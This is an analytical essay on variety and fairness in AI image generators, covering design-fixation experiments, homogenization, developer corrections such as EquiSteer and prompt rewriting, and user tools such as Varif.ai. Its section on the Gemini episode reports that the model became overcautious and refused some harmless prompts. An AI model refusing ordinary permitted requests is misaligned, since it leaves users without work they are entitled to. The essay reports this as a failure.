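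Those people include more than the user. An advertiser may want an all-white cast, but the people who see the advertisement, or who never appear in it, have no say in that choice. Many users have no purpose that bears on gender, so the developer still has to choose a default for them. For DALL·E 3, OpenAI chose to show a broad range of identities when a prompt did not specify a group's make-up, and admitted that the result might not match any particular culture or region. *Democratic governance through DAO-based deliberation and voting for inclusive decision making* explores a collective alternative where users discuss how varied the pictures for such prompts should be.

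This disagreement supports premise 4 of the argument for user tools, that no mix fixed in advance suits every use. A user's choice can still be unfair, because its purpose can be discriminatory.

### One picture, one set or all pictures

A target for the mix of people in twenty pictures of doctors gives little guidance when a user asks for only one. That picture will show a man or a woman, and neither is unfair in itself, though the picture can still portray the person unfairly. The procedure for choosing can be fair, as with a coin toss. SDXL-Inc, a modified version of Stable Diffusion XL built by AlDahoul and colleagues, has twelve variants of the model, each trained for one of two genders and one of six racial groups, and picks a variant at random for each picture. Over 10,000 pictures of "a person", men and women were equally common, and the racial groups nearly so.

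For a designer looking for ideas, the mix of images within the set on the screen matters. If one generator gives every user two men and two women, and another gives half its users four men and the other half four women, both produce equal numbers of men and women overall, but nobody using the second sees both genders. Choosing the gender in each picture by a separate coin toss would reduce this problem, but one user in eight would still get four people of the same gender. To guarantee a mixed set, the program has to plan the pictures together.

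Users also can't infer much about the generator's procedure from one set of images. A set of twenty would include exactly eight women 18% of the time if the generator matched the American workforce, and 12% of the time if it gave men and women equal chances.

The pictures people see shape public beliefs, and those pictures depend on users as well as on the generator. Guilbeault and colleagues suggest that the bias in Google's images comes partly from what people choose to put on their blogs and which pictures audiences prefer. Suppose a generator drew equal numbers of male and female doctors, but users were twice as likely to publish a picture of a man. Two thirds of the published doctors would then be men, and a developer who checked only the generator's output would miss the imbalance.

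## What sameness does to people looking for ideas

Ideation is the early stage of design work, when people gather many ideas before choosing one to develop. Part of Premise 3 in the argument for user tools is that narrow defaults hinder people at this stage. *ACVA-Bench* (2026), a test of how models picture abstract concepts, includes examples of such defaults. When OpenAI's GPT Image 2 drew each word three times, it repeatedly used wedding rings and hearts for "marriage" and open arms or released birds for "freedom". This is a tiny sample, but an illustrator who wanted a fresh way to show marriage would have got little from the marriage pictures.

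Typical pictures waste the illustrator's time and might also limit the illustrator's ideas. People who have seen an example tend to reuse its features, often without noticing, and so consider fewer alternatives. Researchers call this design fixation. In a 1991 study, David Jansson and Steven Smith gave two groups the same design problem but showed an example solution to only one. Both groups produced about the same number of designs, but those from the group that had seen the example were more like it.

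*Innovating with Generative AI* (2026) attributes fixation to memory. Designers looking for their own ideas retrieve the surface features of an example because those come to mind easily. But examples also help. In online design contests, entries are better on average but less original when entrants can see the leading ones.

If AI pictures influence people the way other examples do, narrow defaults could limit people's ideas both by showing them few options and by leading them to copy what they see.

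### Sketching with and without Midjourney

In *The Effects of Generative AI on Design Fixation and Divergent Thinking*, Wadinambiarachchi, Kelly and colleagues (2024) asked 60 people with some visual design experience to sketch as many ideas as possible for a chatbot's avatar in 20 minutes. Everyone received the same written brief and an example avatar, a robot with 14 features that the researchers had listed in advance. Twenty people worked without further help, twenty could use Google Images, and twenty could use Midjourney V4.

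Two raters who did not know the purpose of the study counted how many of the 14 features reappeared in each sketch. Raters also sorted all 277 sketches into 83 types, such as similar robots or similar faces. Variety was the number of types a person drew. An idea's originality was the share of other participants who drew nothing of the same type. The table converts the researchers' statistical estimates into percentages.

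| | No help | Google Images | Midjourney |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example's features repeated in a sketch | 24% | 33% | 35% |
| Number of sketches, compared with no help | 100% | 61% | 81% |
| Types beyond the first, compared with no help | 100% | 68% | 75% |
| Other participants who drew the same type | 14% | 15% | 17% |

The fixation result is the most reliable. Midjourney users repeated about five of the 14 features per sketch, while people without help repeated about three. But Google Images users repeated nearly as many as Midjourney users, and the difference between the two tools is too small to support a firm conclusion.

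The other results are weaker. The data are compatible with anything from half as many sketches with Midjourney to a third more. When Wadinambiarachchi and colleagues adjusted for the time people spent sketching, the drop in the number of sketches with Midjourney disappeared, so people probably drew less because they were busy writing prompts and looking at pictures. The researchers call the differences in originality negligible, although their abstract lists lower originality among the main findings.

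The prompts help explain the fixation. They averaged only 3.5 words, 44% of them contained a word from the brief, and 57% mentioned a robot or a chatbot. About 44% of the resulting pictures showed humanoid robots like the example. Participants also tended to repeat more of the example's features in their sketches when the pictures they had just seen repeated more of them (a correlation of 0.56). The correlation doesn't prove that the pictures caused the copying, since someone already thinking about robots would both ask for robots and draw them.

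Some participants moved away from the example but became fixated on Midjourney's pictures instead. One typed "goddess" and then drew three similar women's faces that resembled Midjourney's pictures. Another went through eight rounds of pictures, starting with prompts such as "dragon", and ended with an abstract design unlike the example.

### Later experiments

The closest later test found a clearer disadvantage for AI. In *Stimulating or constraining creativity?*, Lin and Xie (2026) had 41 product design students sketch chairs for ten minutes without help, ten minutes with the image search engine Baidu Images, and ten minutes with the AI system Doubao, in an order that varied between students. Three experts rated the sketches' variety and originality from 1 to 5 without knowing which method had produced which sketch.

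| | No help | Image search | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideas per student | 3.0 | 2.9 | 2.2 |
| Variety | 3.4 | 3.5 | 2.9 |
| Originality | 3.2 | 3.5 | 2.9 |

The students had significantly fewer and less varied ideas with AI than with image search or without help. Their ideas were also significantly less original with AI than with image search, but not significantly less original than without help. But the students rated AI the easiest method to use, and felt that it encouraged them to explore more than working without help did. This is a problem for premise 5, which relies on users noticing when a set of images is too narrow.

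*Generative AI as a cognitive support tool in early-stage design ideation* (Lin, 2026) reports mixed results with a longer task and two tools. Thirty-two design students in Taiwan spent an hour designing a temple-inspired product without AI and another hour on the same brief with ChatGPT and Midjourney. Experts scored the AI-assisted work higher for framing the problem (4.64 against 2.94 out of 5) and lower for innovation (3.40 against 4.66). But they also scored it higher on "creator perspective", which covered how distinctive and original the concept was. The finished concepts did not differ reliably. The experts could see the working notes, so they may have recognised which work involved AI.

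The chat model may have made a difference, because a conversation can suggest directions without supplying a finished picture to copy. *Generative AI configurations across creative phases* reports an experiment in which 120 people generated ideas with either a text-based AI or an image generator. Those with the text-based AI scored 1.24 standard deviations higher on a combined measure of the number, variety and originality of their ideas, which is a very large gap.

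None of these experiments compared a narrow set of AI pictures with a varied set from the same generator, so they are evidence about using image generators and only indirect evidence about sameness. The lost time, the polish of the pictures or the users' inexperience could explain part of the results. Most participants were students or novices working for an hour or less, and Midjourney V4 predates many improvements in newer models.

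### One person's variety and everyone's

A tool can give each person more ideas and still leave the whole group with fewer. If ten designers each get the same five ideas from a generator, the group has only five ideas. If each designer had instead come up with two ideas that no one else had, the group would have had twenty.

Most of the evidence on this effect comes from text. Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser found in 2024 that story ideas from a language model made writers' stories individually better but more alike. *Epitome* (2025) reports a repeat of the experiment in Chinese, in which AI-assisted stories were 9% to 11% more similar to each other than those written without AI.

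Nguyen, Tschiatschek and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks*, studied how the effect grows as more people use the same model, again with text. They measured a group's diversity as the average difference between two texts picked at random. If a share x of the group uses AI, then

diversity = (1 − x)² · H + 2x(1 − x) · B + x² · A

where H is the average difference between two unaided texts, A is the difference between two AI-assisted ones, and B is the difference between one of each. Suppose H is 0.60, B is 0.65 and A is 0.40. Diversity is then 0.60 when nobody uses AI, 0.61 when a fifth of the group does, 0.58 at half and 0.40 when everyone does. The first users can therefore add variety, because their work differs from everyone else's, and the loss comes later. In the researchers' own data on short stories and scientific hypotheses,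 diversity generally fell as use increased, while average quality rose.

Ideas stayed more diverse when people worked with the AI in smaller steps and when the AI drew on a mixture of models and personas. In *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation* (2025), writers who received story plots from ten different AI personas produced stories about as diverse as those of writers without AI. Unlike the sketching experiments, this study changed the variety of what people saw, and its result supports the idea that sameness in the AI's output causes part of the problem.

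For visual work, the evidence is thinner and less consistent. In *One Tool, One Taste?*, Boussioux, Zhao and Cho (2026) collected 73 websites that graduate students had built for 73 different businesses by describing them to an AI tool called Lovable. Although the students' grades rewarded original design, software sorted 88% of the sites into six visual groups. Other reasonable settings gave between three and twelve groups. In nine recorded sessions, students mentioned originality in only 3.4% of their 440 spoken judgments. The study found similar designs but can't show how much of the similarity comes from AI, because it had no comparable websites built without AI. Earlier research had already found websites growing more alike after 2007, partly because designers shared the same software libraries.

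Zhou, Lee and Gu (2025), in *Who expands the human creative frontier with generative AI*, compared artists with and without AI, using data on 31,076 people from an online art platform. They described the subject of each artwork in text, mapped the subjects, and counted the works at the outer edge of the map as new ideas. After Midjourney's release, artists who used AI contributed on average about 2% more such works than similar artists who did not. If both groups had produced the same number of artworks, the AI users would have contributed about 2% fewer. AI users thus added slightly more new subjects because they made more pictures, although each picture was less likely to have a new subject. The method ignores visual style, so it can't detect whether pictures of different subjects look alike.

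### When models feed each other

Hintze, Proschinger Åström and Schossau (2025) removed people from the process in *Autonomous language-image generation loops converge to generic visual motifs*. Stable Diffusion XL drew a picture from a prompt, a second model, LLaVA, described the picture in at most 50 words, and the description became the next prompt. The researchers started from 100 very different prompts and ran each at seven settings for randomness in the descriptions, which made 700 runs of 100 rounds each.

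The subjects soon drifted. A prompt about a prime minister studying strategy documents led to pictures of people reading in a library, and later of a luxurious red room. By the end, the researchers could sort all 700 runs into 12 groups, including stormy lighthouses, gothic cathedrals and city streets at night. They call the result "visual elevator music", and adding more randomness did not prevent it.

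The count of 12 groups is approximate. The sorting method produces groups whatever the data, and it gave 14 to 20 when the researchers analysed the settings separately. Some groups are broad, such as landscapes and animals in dramatic light. The instruction to describe each picture in "vivid, artistic terms" may have favoured dramatic scenes.

A further test used four image generators and four describing models. The choice of describing model accounted for 13.6% of the variation in how much the content changed per round, and the choice of generator for only 0.2%. Much of the drift may therefore come from what the descriptions leave out or add. *Investigating Associational Biases in Inter-Model Communication of Large Generative Models* (2026) reports that a similar loop settled within a few rounds, which means only that each picture resembled the one before it. Hintze and colleagues had a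 stronger result, because their runs ended up alike even with different starting points.

Their experiment shows what can happen when nobody corrects the drift. We can learn little from it about a designer who remembers the original idea, rejects a lighthouse and rewrites the prompt, though stories that people retell from memory also drift towards familiar forms. The loop is most relevant to automated products in which one model evaluates or rewrites another's output, and to users who accept whatever comes back.

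### Are users' own prompts to blame?

De Rosa Palmini and Cetinic (2024) argue in *Patterns of Creativity* that AI pictures look alike partly because people ask for the same things. Online guides taught users to add stock phrases such as "cinematic", "highly detailed" and "8k", and popular styles such as fantasy and anime recur in prompts. The researchers designed three measures of a prompt's originality, based on how rare its words, word sequences and themes are, and applied them to large collections of prompts from 2022 to 2024.

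These measures score only the prompts, so they can't show how much of the sameness in the pictures comes from users. The measure for words also multiplies a prompt's score by its length, which favours long prompts over short ones with unusual words.

Still, users clearly play some part. Wadinambiarachchi's participants copied the brief. *Stable Diffusion Models Reveal a Persisting Human–AI Gap in Visual Creativity* also reports that human raters found AI pictures much more creative when people had supplied more of the ideas.

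But uniform prompts can't be the whole explanation, because a single prompt run many times already gives narrow results. Unusual prompts don't always help, because they can trigger Midjourney's default images, such as the woman with the cloud. Simonen and colleagues consider this a particular problem for artists looking for something new.

The two causes add up, because a generator with narrow defaults produces similar images from any one prompt, and people who write similar prompts get less variety from one prompt to the next. Better prompts can therefore make up for some of a generator's narrowness, but only if users think of them.

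### When a typical picture is the right one

Many people who use an image generator aren't looking for new ideas. A designer who needs a small icon for a wedding website may want rings, because visitors will recognise them at once. Boussioux and colleagues cite research in which people preferred typical designs at first sight and unusual ones only after seeing them repeatedly. A children's book also needs a character to look the same on every page.

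Variety slows such users down. If 80% of a generator's pictures show the kind someone wants, that person needs 1.25 attempts on average. If the generator spreads its pictures evenly over four kinds, the average rises to four. Designers in *Generative AI in Game Design* valued image generators for producing concept art in minutes instead of hours, although they gave up some control over the result.

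The kind of variety people need can also change during a project. Someone designing a logo for an AI startup, one of the topics in Michelessa and colleagues' interviews with designers, might want many different shapes on the first day and one shape in several colours a week later.

Variety is most useful before people know what to ask for. If a generator draws yellow bananas by default, a designer who wants a green one can type "a green banana". But a designer who hasn't thought of green will see it only if the generator produces it without being asked. Even when the images are varied, looking at them takes time away from drawing. Wadinambiarachchi and colleagues conclude that, in a short session, people did better to spend their time sketching than looking for inspiration from AI.

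## Corrections made by developers

The simplest remedy for narrow defaults is for the developer to widen them for everyone. A developer can change the training data, the trained model, the random noise that sampling starts from, the numbers passing through the network as it generates an image, or the user's prompt. Each method works to some extent, and each can go wrong in its own way. If no mix fixed in advance suits every use (premise 4 of the argument for user tools), widening the defaults for everyone can never be enough.

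### Changing the data or the model

Developers' choices about training data affect who appears in generated pictures, even when they make those choices for other reasons. OpenAI filtered sexual and violent pictures out of the training data for its DALL·E models. A disproportionate share of the pictures removed by the filter for sexual content showed women, so the models learned from fewer pictures of women. For DALL·E 3, the company relaxed the broad filters and added narrower ones for graphic material. It reports that this reduced the bias against drawing women.

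Developers can also adjust a finished model with further training. OpenAI planned to add more diverse examples to the later training of GPT-4o's image generator, and the bonus for unusual pictures in DiverseGRPO is another example of this approach. *EquiSteer* (Gaintseva, Achara and colleagues, 2026) compared several published corrections on Stable Diffusion 1.5, an old open model, using 1,000 pictures for each of eight occupations. Without correction, the rarer gender's share was on average 40 percentage points below an even split. A fine-tuning method from 2023 reduced the gap to 26 points but made the pictures noticeably less realistic by an automatic measure. Another method, Fair Diffusion, reduced it to 17 points but overshot for pilots, raising the share of women from 15% to 74%.

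### Spreading out the starting noise

Harrington and colleagues leave the model and the prompt alone and change only the starting noise. Their program usually works on four pictures at a time:

1. It draws four random noises and generates a picture from each.
2. It scores the set for variety and each picture for quality.
3. It calculates how a small change to each number in the noise would affect the scores, and adjusts the numbers to raise them.
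4. It generates the pictures again and repeats the process until the set is varied enough or the allotted time runs out.

The quantity it tries to raise is

a × (variety of the set) + b × (average quality) − c × (penalty for unlikely noise)

where a, b and c are weights that the researchers choose. The penalty is needed because the model learned to work with ordinary random noise and may draw badly from anything else. The choice of variety measure also matters. A program that maximises the average difference between pairs of pictures can succeed by making one picture very strange, so the researchers got better results with measures of the whole set.

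The table shows the results for sets of four pictures. DreamSim measures how different two pictures look to people, and HPSv2 is a reward model used here to measure quality. The search method generates 64 candidates and keeps four that differ.

| Model | Method | Vendi score (maximum 4) | DreamSim | HPSv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SDXL-Turbo | Ordinary sampling | 2.00 | 0.262 | 0.284 |
| SDXL-Turbo | Search | 2.77 | 0.336 | 0.273 |
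| SDXL-Turbo | Noise optimisation | 4.00 | 0.457 | 0.292 |
| FLUX.1 schnell | Ordinary sampling | 2.01 | 0.307 | 0.304 |
| FLUX.1 schnell | Search | 2.47 | 0.413 | 0.296 |
| FLUX.1 schnell | Noise optimisation | 2.75 | 0.446 | 0.293 |

The perfect Vendi score for SDXL-Turbo is limited evidence of variety, because the program was maximising a closely related score computed from the same embeddings. The DreamSim score, which rose by about three quarters, is better evidence because the program did not use it. Quality went up slightly for SDXL-Turbo and down slightly for FLUX.1 schnell. The method also helped with detailed prompts averaging 67 words. FLUX.1 schnell's ordinary sets for these prompts had a Vendi score of only 1.79, so long prompts don't fix the lack of variety by themselves.

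The main drawback is speed. One round takes about 0.35 seconds for SDXL-Turbo and 1.1 seconds for FLUX.1 schnell on an A100, a data-centre chip. The settings used for the table allow up to 150 rounds for SDXL-Turbo and 80 for FLUX.1 schnell, so a set of four images could take 52 or 87 seconds. Harrington and colleagues also report a case in which about two seconds of optimisation on SDXL-Turbo gave as much variety as an 11-second search.

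In the same work, optimisation mostly changed the noise's coarse patterns, its broad patches rather than its fine grain. Starting with pink noise, which has stronger coarse patterns, takes less computation because it needs no optimisation. It raised the Vendi score from 2.00 to 2.14 for SDXL-Turbo and from 2.01 to 2.21 for FLUX.1 schnell.

Noise optimisation has no target for any label, so it may vary the colour of a car, the camera angle or the person, depending on which changes raise the variety score. The quality score could work against fairness, since Abdel Magid and colleagues found that raising an HPS score through noise optimisation tended to make people look white. Harrington and colleagues combine such a score with a reward for variety, which may offset the effect, but they did not count who appeared in the pictures.

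### Steering inside the network

Gaintseva and colleagues' method, EquiSteer, aims for particular shares of each group among the images. It acts on the network's cross-attention layers, where the words of the prompt influence each region of the picture. These layers produce a long list of numbers for each region, and some directions in the space of such lists correspond to traits such as looking male or old.

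To find the directions for gender, the researchers ran 126 pairs of prompts that differed only in gender, such as "a man on a beach" and "a woman on a beach", and compared the resulting numbers. They did this once per model. After that, the program takes these steps for every picture:

1. In the first round of sampling, it measures how strongly the numbers point in each label's direction. If the signal is strong, it assumes that the user specified the attribute, as in "a male doctor", and changes nothing.
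2. Otherwise it picks a label at random, with equal chances for each.
3. It removes whatever the numbers already contain along the directions for that attribute.
4. It adds the chosen label's direction, at the strength typical of prompts that name the label.

Steps 3 and 4 amount to

c_new = (I − UUᵀ) c + α s

where c is the list of numbers for one region, (I − UUᵀ) removes the part of c that lies along the attribute's directions, s is the direction of the chosen label, and α is the strength. In a toy version with two numbers, the first of which measures how male the picture looks, (5, 3) becomes (0, 3) and then, if the program has picked "female", (−4, 3). The second number, which might stand for the background, stays the same. The program repeats this in every cross-attention layer and at every step of sampling.

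On Stable Diffusion 1.5, EquiSteer reduced the average gender gap from 40 points to 5. Women's share of CEOs rose from 3% to 48%, and men's share of nurses from under 1% to 43%. For race, the most trustworthy figures come from two people who labelled pictures without knowing which ones EquiSteer had corrected, because CLIP, the researchers' usual labelling tool, often failed to recognise white people. Of the people GPT-4o labelled as white, CLIP gave the same label to only 26% in SDXL's pictures and 5% in SANA's.

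| Human label | SDXL | SDXL with EquiSteer | SANA | SANA with EquiSteer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 68% | 16% | 66% | 15% |
| Black | 3% | 32% | 0% | 22% |
| Asian | 3% | 20% | 23% | 21% |
| Indian | 8% | 24% | 0% | 28% |
| Latino | 18% | 9% | 11% | 14% |

The change is far too large to be due to chance, although each column covers only 50 pictures and the two labellers agreed on race only about 80% of the time. The five shares are much closer to equal than before, but Latino people's share of SDXL's pictures halved.

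The evidence on gender is less consistent. In the human-labelled sample, women's share moved further from half after the correction, falling from 42% to 39% for SDXL and from 36% to 24% for SANA. These samples are again small, and the figures pool eight occupations, so male CEOs and female nurses may have balanced each other out before the correction. In the researchers' larger tests of SDXL, the remaining gender gap was 7.5 points in one test with 1,000 pictures per occupation but about 24 points in another with 100, a difference too large to be due to chance.

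EquiSteer hardly changed automatic scores for realism and how well pictures matched their captions. Gaintseva and colleagues computed those scores using captions of everyday photographs, many of which show no people, so the scores are weak evidence about portraits. They call the extra computing time "modest" but give no timings.

The check in step 1 determines whether the method follows the user's request. At the normal threshold, SANA always drew the gender named in the prompt. When the researchers doubled the threshold, which makes the program intervene more often, requests for a man produced one only 56% of the time. Long prompts raise the signal, so the program wrongly leaves some of them uncorrected. The program also runs only one check per picture, so in a scene with "a male doctor and a nurse", the word "male" can stop the correction for the nurse as well. The researchers set the threshold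 with prompts such as "a photo of a male cleaner", and it is unclear how the program would treat "a pope", which implies a gender without naming one.

Equal shares are also only one possible target for a fair set of images. The method works with any shares, so a developer who uses it still has to choose which to aim for.

### Rewriting the prompt

A developer can change the prompts an image model receives instead of changing the model itself. When OpenAI added DALL·E 3 to ChatGPT in 2023, GPT-4 wrote the image prompts and filled in details if a user's request was vague. In an early trial, the people in the pictures were mostly white, young and female, so OpenAI adjusted GPT-4's instructions so that it would describe more varied people. GPT-4 would then expand a request for a portrait of a veterinarian into a fuller scene with a particular kind of person in it.

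Describing one person in a prompt can change how another person is drawn. OpenAI tried a prompt for a woman playing the violin beside a man playing the guitar. When the prompt described the guitarist as Asian, the violinist also came out Asian, but the word "African" had no such effect. Early versions of the rewriting also added people to scenes that had none and gave human characteristics to things that weren't human.

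OpenAI scored several versions of its system on how well they followed its own guidelines for prompts. The scores are meaningful only relative to each other. The system scored 60.8 with the original instructions and 64.0 with tuned ones. Adding a second rewriting step for each prompt raised the score to 75.3 or 77.1, depending on the language model. OpenAI launched the version that scored 64.0, citing speed, performance and user experience, so most of the improvement it had found did not reach users at launch.

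Rewriting is still common. According to OpenAI's developer documentation, the chat model automatically revises prompts "for improved performance", and programmers can read the result in a field called "revised_prompt". xAI's documentation describes a tool that has the chat model write the image prompt, and a separate route for programmers who want to send an exact prompt. This does not prove that either company adds words about gender or race. With OpenAI's model, a programmer could check by sending "a doctor" a hundred times and counting such words in the revised prompts, which makes rewriting easier to audit than a change inside the network.

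### The Gemini episode

The best-known failed correction came in February 2024, three weeks after Google let its Gemini chatbot generate pictures of people. Gemini produced pictures of Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings, and Gizmodo (2024) also reported that it appeared to refuse to draw white people. *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch as complaints surge* (Morris, 2024) describes critics, including Elon Musk, who called the company "woke".

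Raghavan (2024), a senior vice president at Google, gave the company's explanation in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*. Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people, because its users live all over the world and someone who asks for football players or a person walking a dog probably doesn't want to see people of only one ethnicity. The tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". The model also became much more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless prompts. Raghavan denied that Google had wanted it to refuse pictures of any group.

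Google switched off all pictures of people and promised extensive testing before switching them back on. Raghavan did not explain whether the tuning had changed the model, the prompts or both, so we can't tell from this episode which kind of correction is riskier. The error he describes could occur with any of them. A rule for varying people needs a way to recognise prompts where the user has named a group, such as "a white veterinarian with a dog", and prompts where the historical setting determines who should appear, such as a request for a German soldier in 1943.

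### Measuring over-correction

*The Factuality Tax of Diversity-Intervened Text-to-Image Generation* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2024) measures how much a blunt correction reduces historical accuracy. Its test, DoFaiR, has 756 entries, each pairing a historical event with a group of participants and listing the races or genders involved. The researchers used GPT-4o to propose the events and fill in the facts from Wikipedia passages. Two people checked 130 entries and found about 93% of the facts correct.

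The researchers asked DALL·E 3 and Stable Diffusion 2.0 for pictures of each group, with and without a phrase asking for diversity, such as "from diverse racial groups". FairFace then sorted the faces into seven racial categories. A picture scored a point for each category that it correctly included or left out. The surplus in the table is how far the average number of racial categories per picture exceeded the historical number.

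| Prompt for DALL·E 3 | Racial categories right | Surplus categories |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 64.9% | 1.3 |
| With "from diverse racial groups" | 56.6% | 2.0 |
| With the phrase and facts from Wikipedia | 68.6% | 1.0 |

The phrase made the pictures less accurate, but they were far from accurate without it. Part of the surplus may come from FairFace, since one misread face in a group portrait can add a category. Wan and colleagues report four identical gender results for DALL·E 3 and Stable Diffusion with this phrase, probably because of a copying error. With a differently worded phrase, DALL·E 3's accuracy on gender fell from 78% to 70%.

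The last row of the table shows their remedy. Before the image model runs, a program looks up who took part in the event, and a language model adds these facts to the prompt. For race, the remedy more than made up for the damage. The test favours the remedy somewhat, because both the added facts and the correct answers come from Wikipedia.

Friedrich and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with DivBench, their set of 60 prompts that either leave gender and race open or settle them. They measured over-correction by precision:

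precision = labels that belong ÷ all labels that appear

If the pictures of a pope include both men and women, precision for gender is one half, because only one of the two labels belongs. Researchers applied three corrections to Stable Diffusion 3.5. The first pushed each picture towards a random gender and race whatever the prompt, which added variety but also labels that didn't belong. The other two first had a language model complete a sentence several times about what the face of "a pope" or "a CEO" looks like, and used the majority answer to decide which attributes to vary. One then steered the sampling, and the other rewrote the prompt. Rewriting the prompt scored best both at including labels that belonged and at leaving out those that didn't.

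A language model can easily supply the fact that popes are men, so these results may not extend to more obscure cases. DivBench is also sensitive to labelling mistakes. Because its scores measure coverage, a single mislabelled face among the 100 pictures for a prompt could count as an over-correction.

OpenAI has its own test for prompts with a settled answer, such as "the founding fathers", which measures how often the people in the pictures have the expected attributes. OpenAI reported 92% for DALL·E 3 and 97% for GPT-4o. The company doesn't count it as an error when a user explicitly asks for an ahistorical picture and gets one. DALL·E 3 did much worse on DoFaiR, which has many mixed groups and seven racial categories to get right for each.

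GPT-4o also produced more varied people than DALL·E 3 when prompts left race and gender open. A developer can therefore improve accuracy and variety together, and the loss of accuracy that Wan and colleagues call a "factuality tax" comes from crude corrections rather than from variety itself. It is hard to say whether the improvement has lasted, because OpenAI's cards for Images 2.0 and Images 2.5 give no such score.

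### The case for a good default

The strongest argument for correcting defaults is that they affect people who never open a settings panel. Suppose 20% of the doctors a generator depicts are women, and 1% of the pictures come from users who set the mix themselves. Even if all those users asked only for women, the overall share would rise to 20.8%. If the developer raised the default to 40%, the overall share would about double. The default also matters for people who want only one picture, since they have no other pictures to compare it with.

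Leaving a model uncorrected isn't neutral either, because earlier decisions may already have skewed it. A filter on DALL·E's training data, for example, unintentionally reduced the share of pictures showing women. But a developer's mistakes reach as many users as its improvements do, as Google found.

Premise 4 is true as worded. One fixed mix can't suit both "a doctor" and "the founding fathers", and Gemini failed because it applied the same rule to both. Developers can instead let the correction depend on the prompt. The tests with historical facts and language models suggest that this handles many of the cases where wording or history determines who should appear. OpenAI eventually wants to adapt its defaults to the user's location as well, which would help a teacher in Tokyo who wants pictures of typical local doctors.

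It wouldn't help the illustrator in Tokyo who is working on a textbook for Latvian schools, unless the prompt mentioned Latvia. A generator also couldn't infer from "president of the United States" that a novelist has a future woman president in mind. Premise 4 therefore holds only in the narrower sense that a developer can't build in a purpose the user hasn't expressed. That is a good reason to give users control over the mix, but it doesn't justify leaving the defaults as they are.

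## Tools that let users check and set the mix

Several research groups have built tools that let users set the mix of pictures themselves. Most support verification, steering or both, two steps that can be repeated in turn. Verification means labelling a set of generated images and comparing each label's share with the share the user wants, as given in a target distribution. Steering means changing the prompts, the sampling or the selection of pictures so that the next set comes closer to the target.

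Suppose a user wants ten women among twenty doctors and the first set has four. Verification shows that six of the twenty pictures, or 30%, would need a different label to match the target. The user can then steer, for example by asking for a woman in ten of the next twenty prompts. The user has to verify the new set too, because a generator doesn't always draw what the prompt names, as with the woman mover who was drawn as a man.

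### How Varif.ai works

Michelessa and colleagues built Varif.ai to let users check and set the mix in one window. They first interviewed eight people, five of them professional artists or designers, and watched them use a plain prompt box that returned ten pictures at a time. Six of the eight considered a set diverse if it covered many different labels, which is closer to coverage than to entropy. Participants mentioned style and colour most often, followed by background. They sometimes wanted unequal shares. For example, an animator drawing cockroaches in a sewer wanted the manhole in the centre of most pictures and in a corner of a few.

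The resulting tool works like this:

1. The user types a prompt, such as "an image of a kind doctor during a consultation", and a number of pictures. SDXL Lightning, a fast version of Stable Diffusion XL, draws them. Ten pictures take about six seconds on a data-centre chip.
2. The user names an attribute to check, such as ethnicity, or asks for a suggestion. A language model, LLaMA-2, proposes labels that suit the prompt. For "age", it proposes decades from the 30s to the 70s if the prompt is about a doctor, but labels such as "newly built" and "ancient" if it is about a bridge. The user can edit the list.
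3. CLIP gives each picture the best-matching label from the list.
4. A bar chart shows how many pictures have each label. Pointing at a bar highlights its pictures.
5. The user moves a slider on each bar to set the share of that label in the next set, or presses a button that makes all the shares equal.
6. For each new picture, the program draws one label per attribute at random, in the proportions that the user set, and adds the labels to the prompt.
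7. The generator draws the new set, CLIP labels it, and the user can go round again or return to an earlier set.

In the researchers' example, CLIP classified more than 80% of the doctors in the first set of images as Caucasian and the rest as Hispanic or Middle Eastern. The user then added the label "Native American", made all the shares equal and generated a new set.

An ordinary prompt describes only one picture, so someone who types "diverse doctors" may get a crowd of different doctors in every picture, as happened to some people in a later test. In the sixth step, Varif.ai avoids this by giving each picture its own prompt, so the variety appears between pictures rather than within them.

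The eight interviewees also found limits when they came back to try the tool. The program adds labels to the end of the prompt without specifying what they describe, so a designer who wanted vibrant frogs got vibrant backgrounds. Another participant solved a similar problem by renaming the attribute to "building color". The program also picks the value of each attribute independently. One participant wanted community centres that were crowded by day and empty at night, but with equal shares for both attributes, half the prompts would contain the wrong pairing. Each attribute also makes the prompt longer, and the generator can't process prompts beyond a certain length.

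### Random labels or fixed quotas

Drawing labels at random produces the right shares on average but often misses them in a small set. Suppose an attribute has five labels at 20% each and the user asks for ten images. The chance that all five labels appear in the prompts is

1 − 5 × 0.8¹⁰ + 10 × 0.6¹⁰ − 10 × 0.4¹⁰ + 5 × 0.2¹⁰ ≈ 0.52

The first subtraction removes the cases in which a particular label is missing, and the later terms correct for counting some cases more than once. So even if the user set equal shares and the generator followed every prompt perfectly, almost half of ten-image sets would lack at least one label. With twenty images, the chance that all five labels appear rises to 94%.

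Fixed quotas would avoid this. The program would write exactly two prompts for each label and randomise only their order. It could also set quotas for combinations, such as five crowded daytime scenes and five empty night-time ones, which would solve the community-centre problem as well.

In *Who Defines Fairness?*, Nizam and Davis (2026) built a tool that uses quotas for each group. If a group's target share is q and the user wants N pictures, the tool writes about q × N prompts that name the group. The user can ask for equal shares, enter other shares, or have GPT-4o supply population figures for a country or the world, along with its sources and a confidence score. For a prompt such as "a smiling person", which has no reliable figures, the tool uses equal shares of six skin types.

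The tests of quotas covered thirty occupations, with fifty pictures of each before the change and fifty after. In the ten most prestigious occupations, one version of Stable Diffusion originally gave fewer than 2% of people skin tones in the darkest third of the scale. Equal quotas raised the share to 30%. All four generators tested came closer to an even spread of skin tones, but all were older models.

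A quota controls only the prompts, so users still have to check the finished pictures. Nizam and Davis also tried three earlier correction methods, and two of them made the spread of skin tones less even than no correction did. They think this happened because captions in the training data seldom mention light skin, so words for light skin had little effect on the pictures, while words for dark skin changed them a lot. Quotas reduced this problem in their tests but can't guarantee to prevent it.

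### How well users did with Varif.ai

Michelessa and colleagues tested Varif.ai with twenty people, asking each to generate varied pictures of doctors, birds or cars. Each person did the task once with Varif.ai and once with a version that had only a prompt box, and the order varied between participants. The table also shows the score for the unchanged starting prompt. Span measures how wide a range a set of images covers, not how evenly the labels are spread.

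| | Starting prompt | Prompting alone | Varif.ai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diversity (span) | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.65 |
| Minutes on the task | | 6.3 | 10.2 |
| Rounds of generation | | 3.5 | 3.7 |

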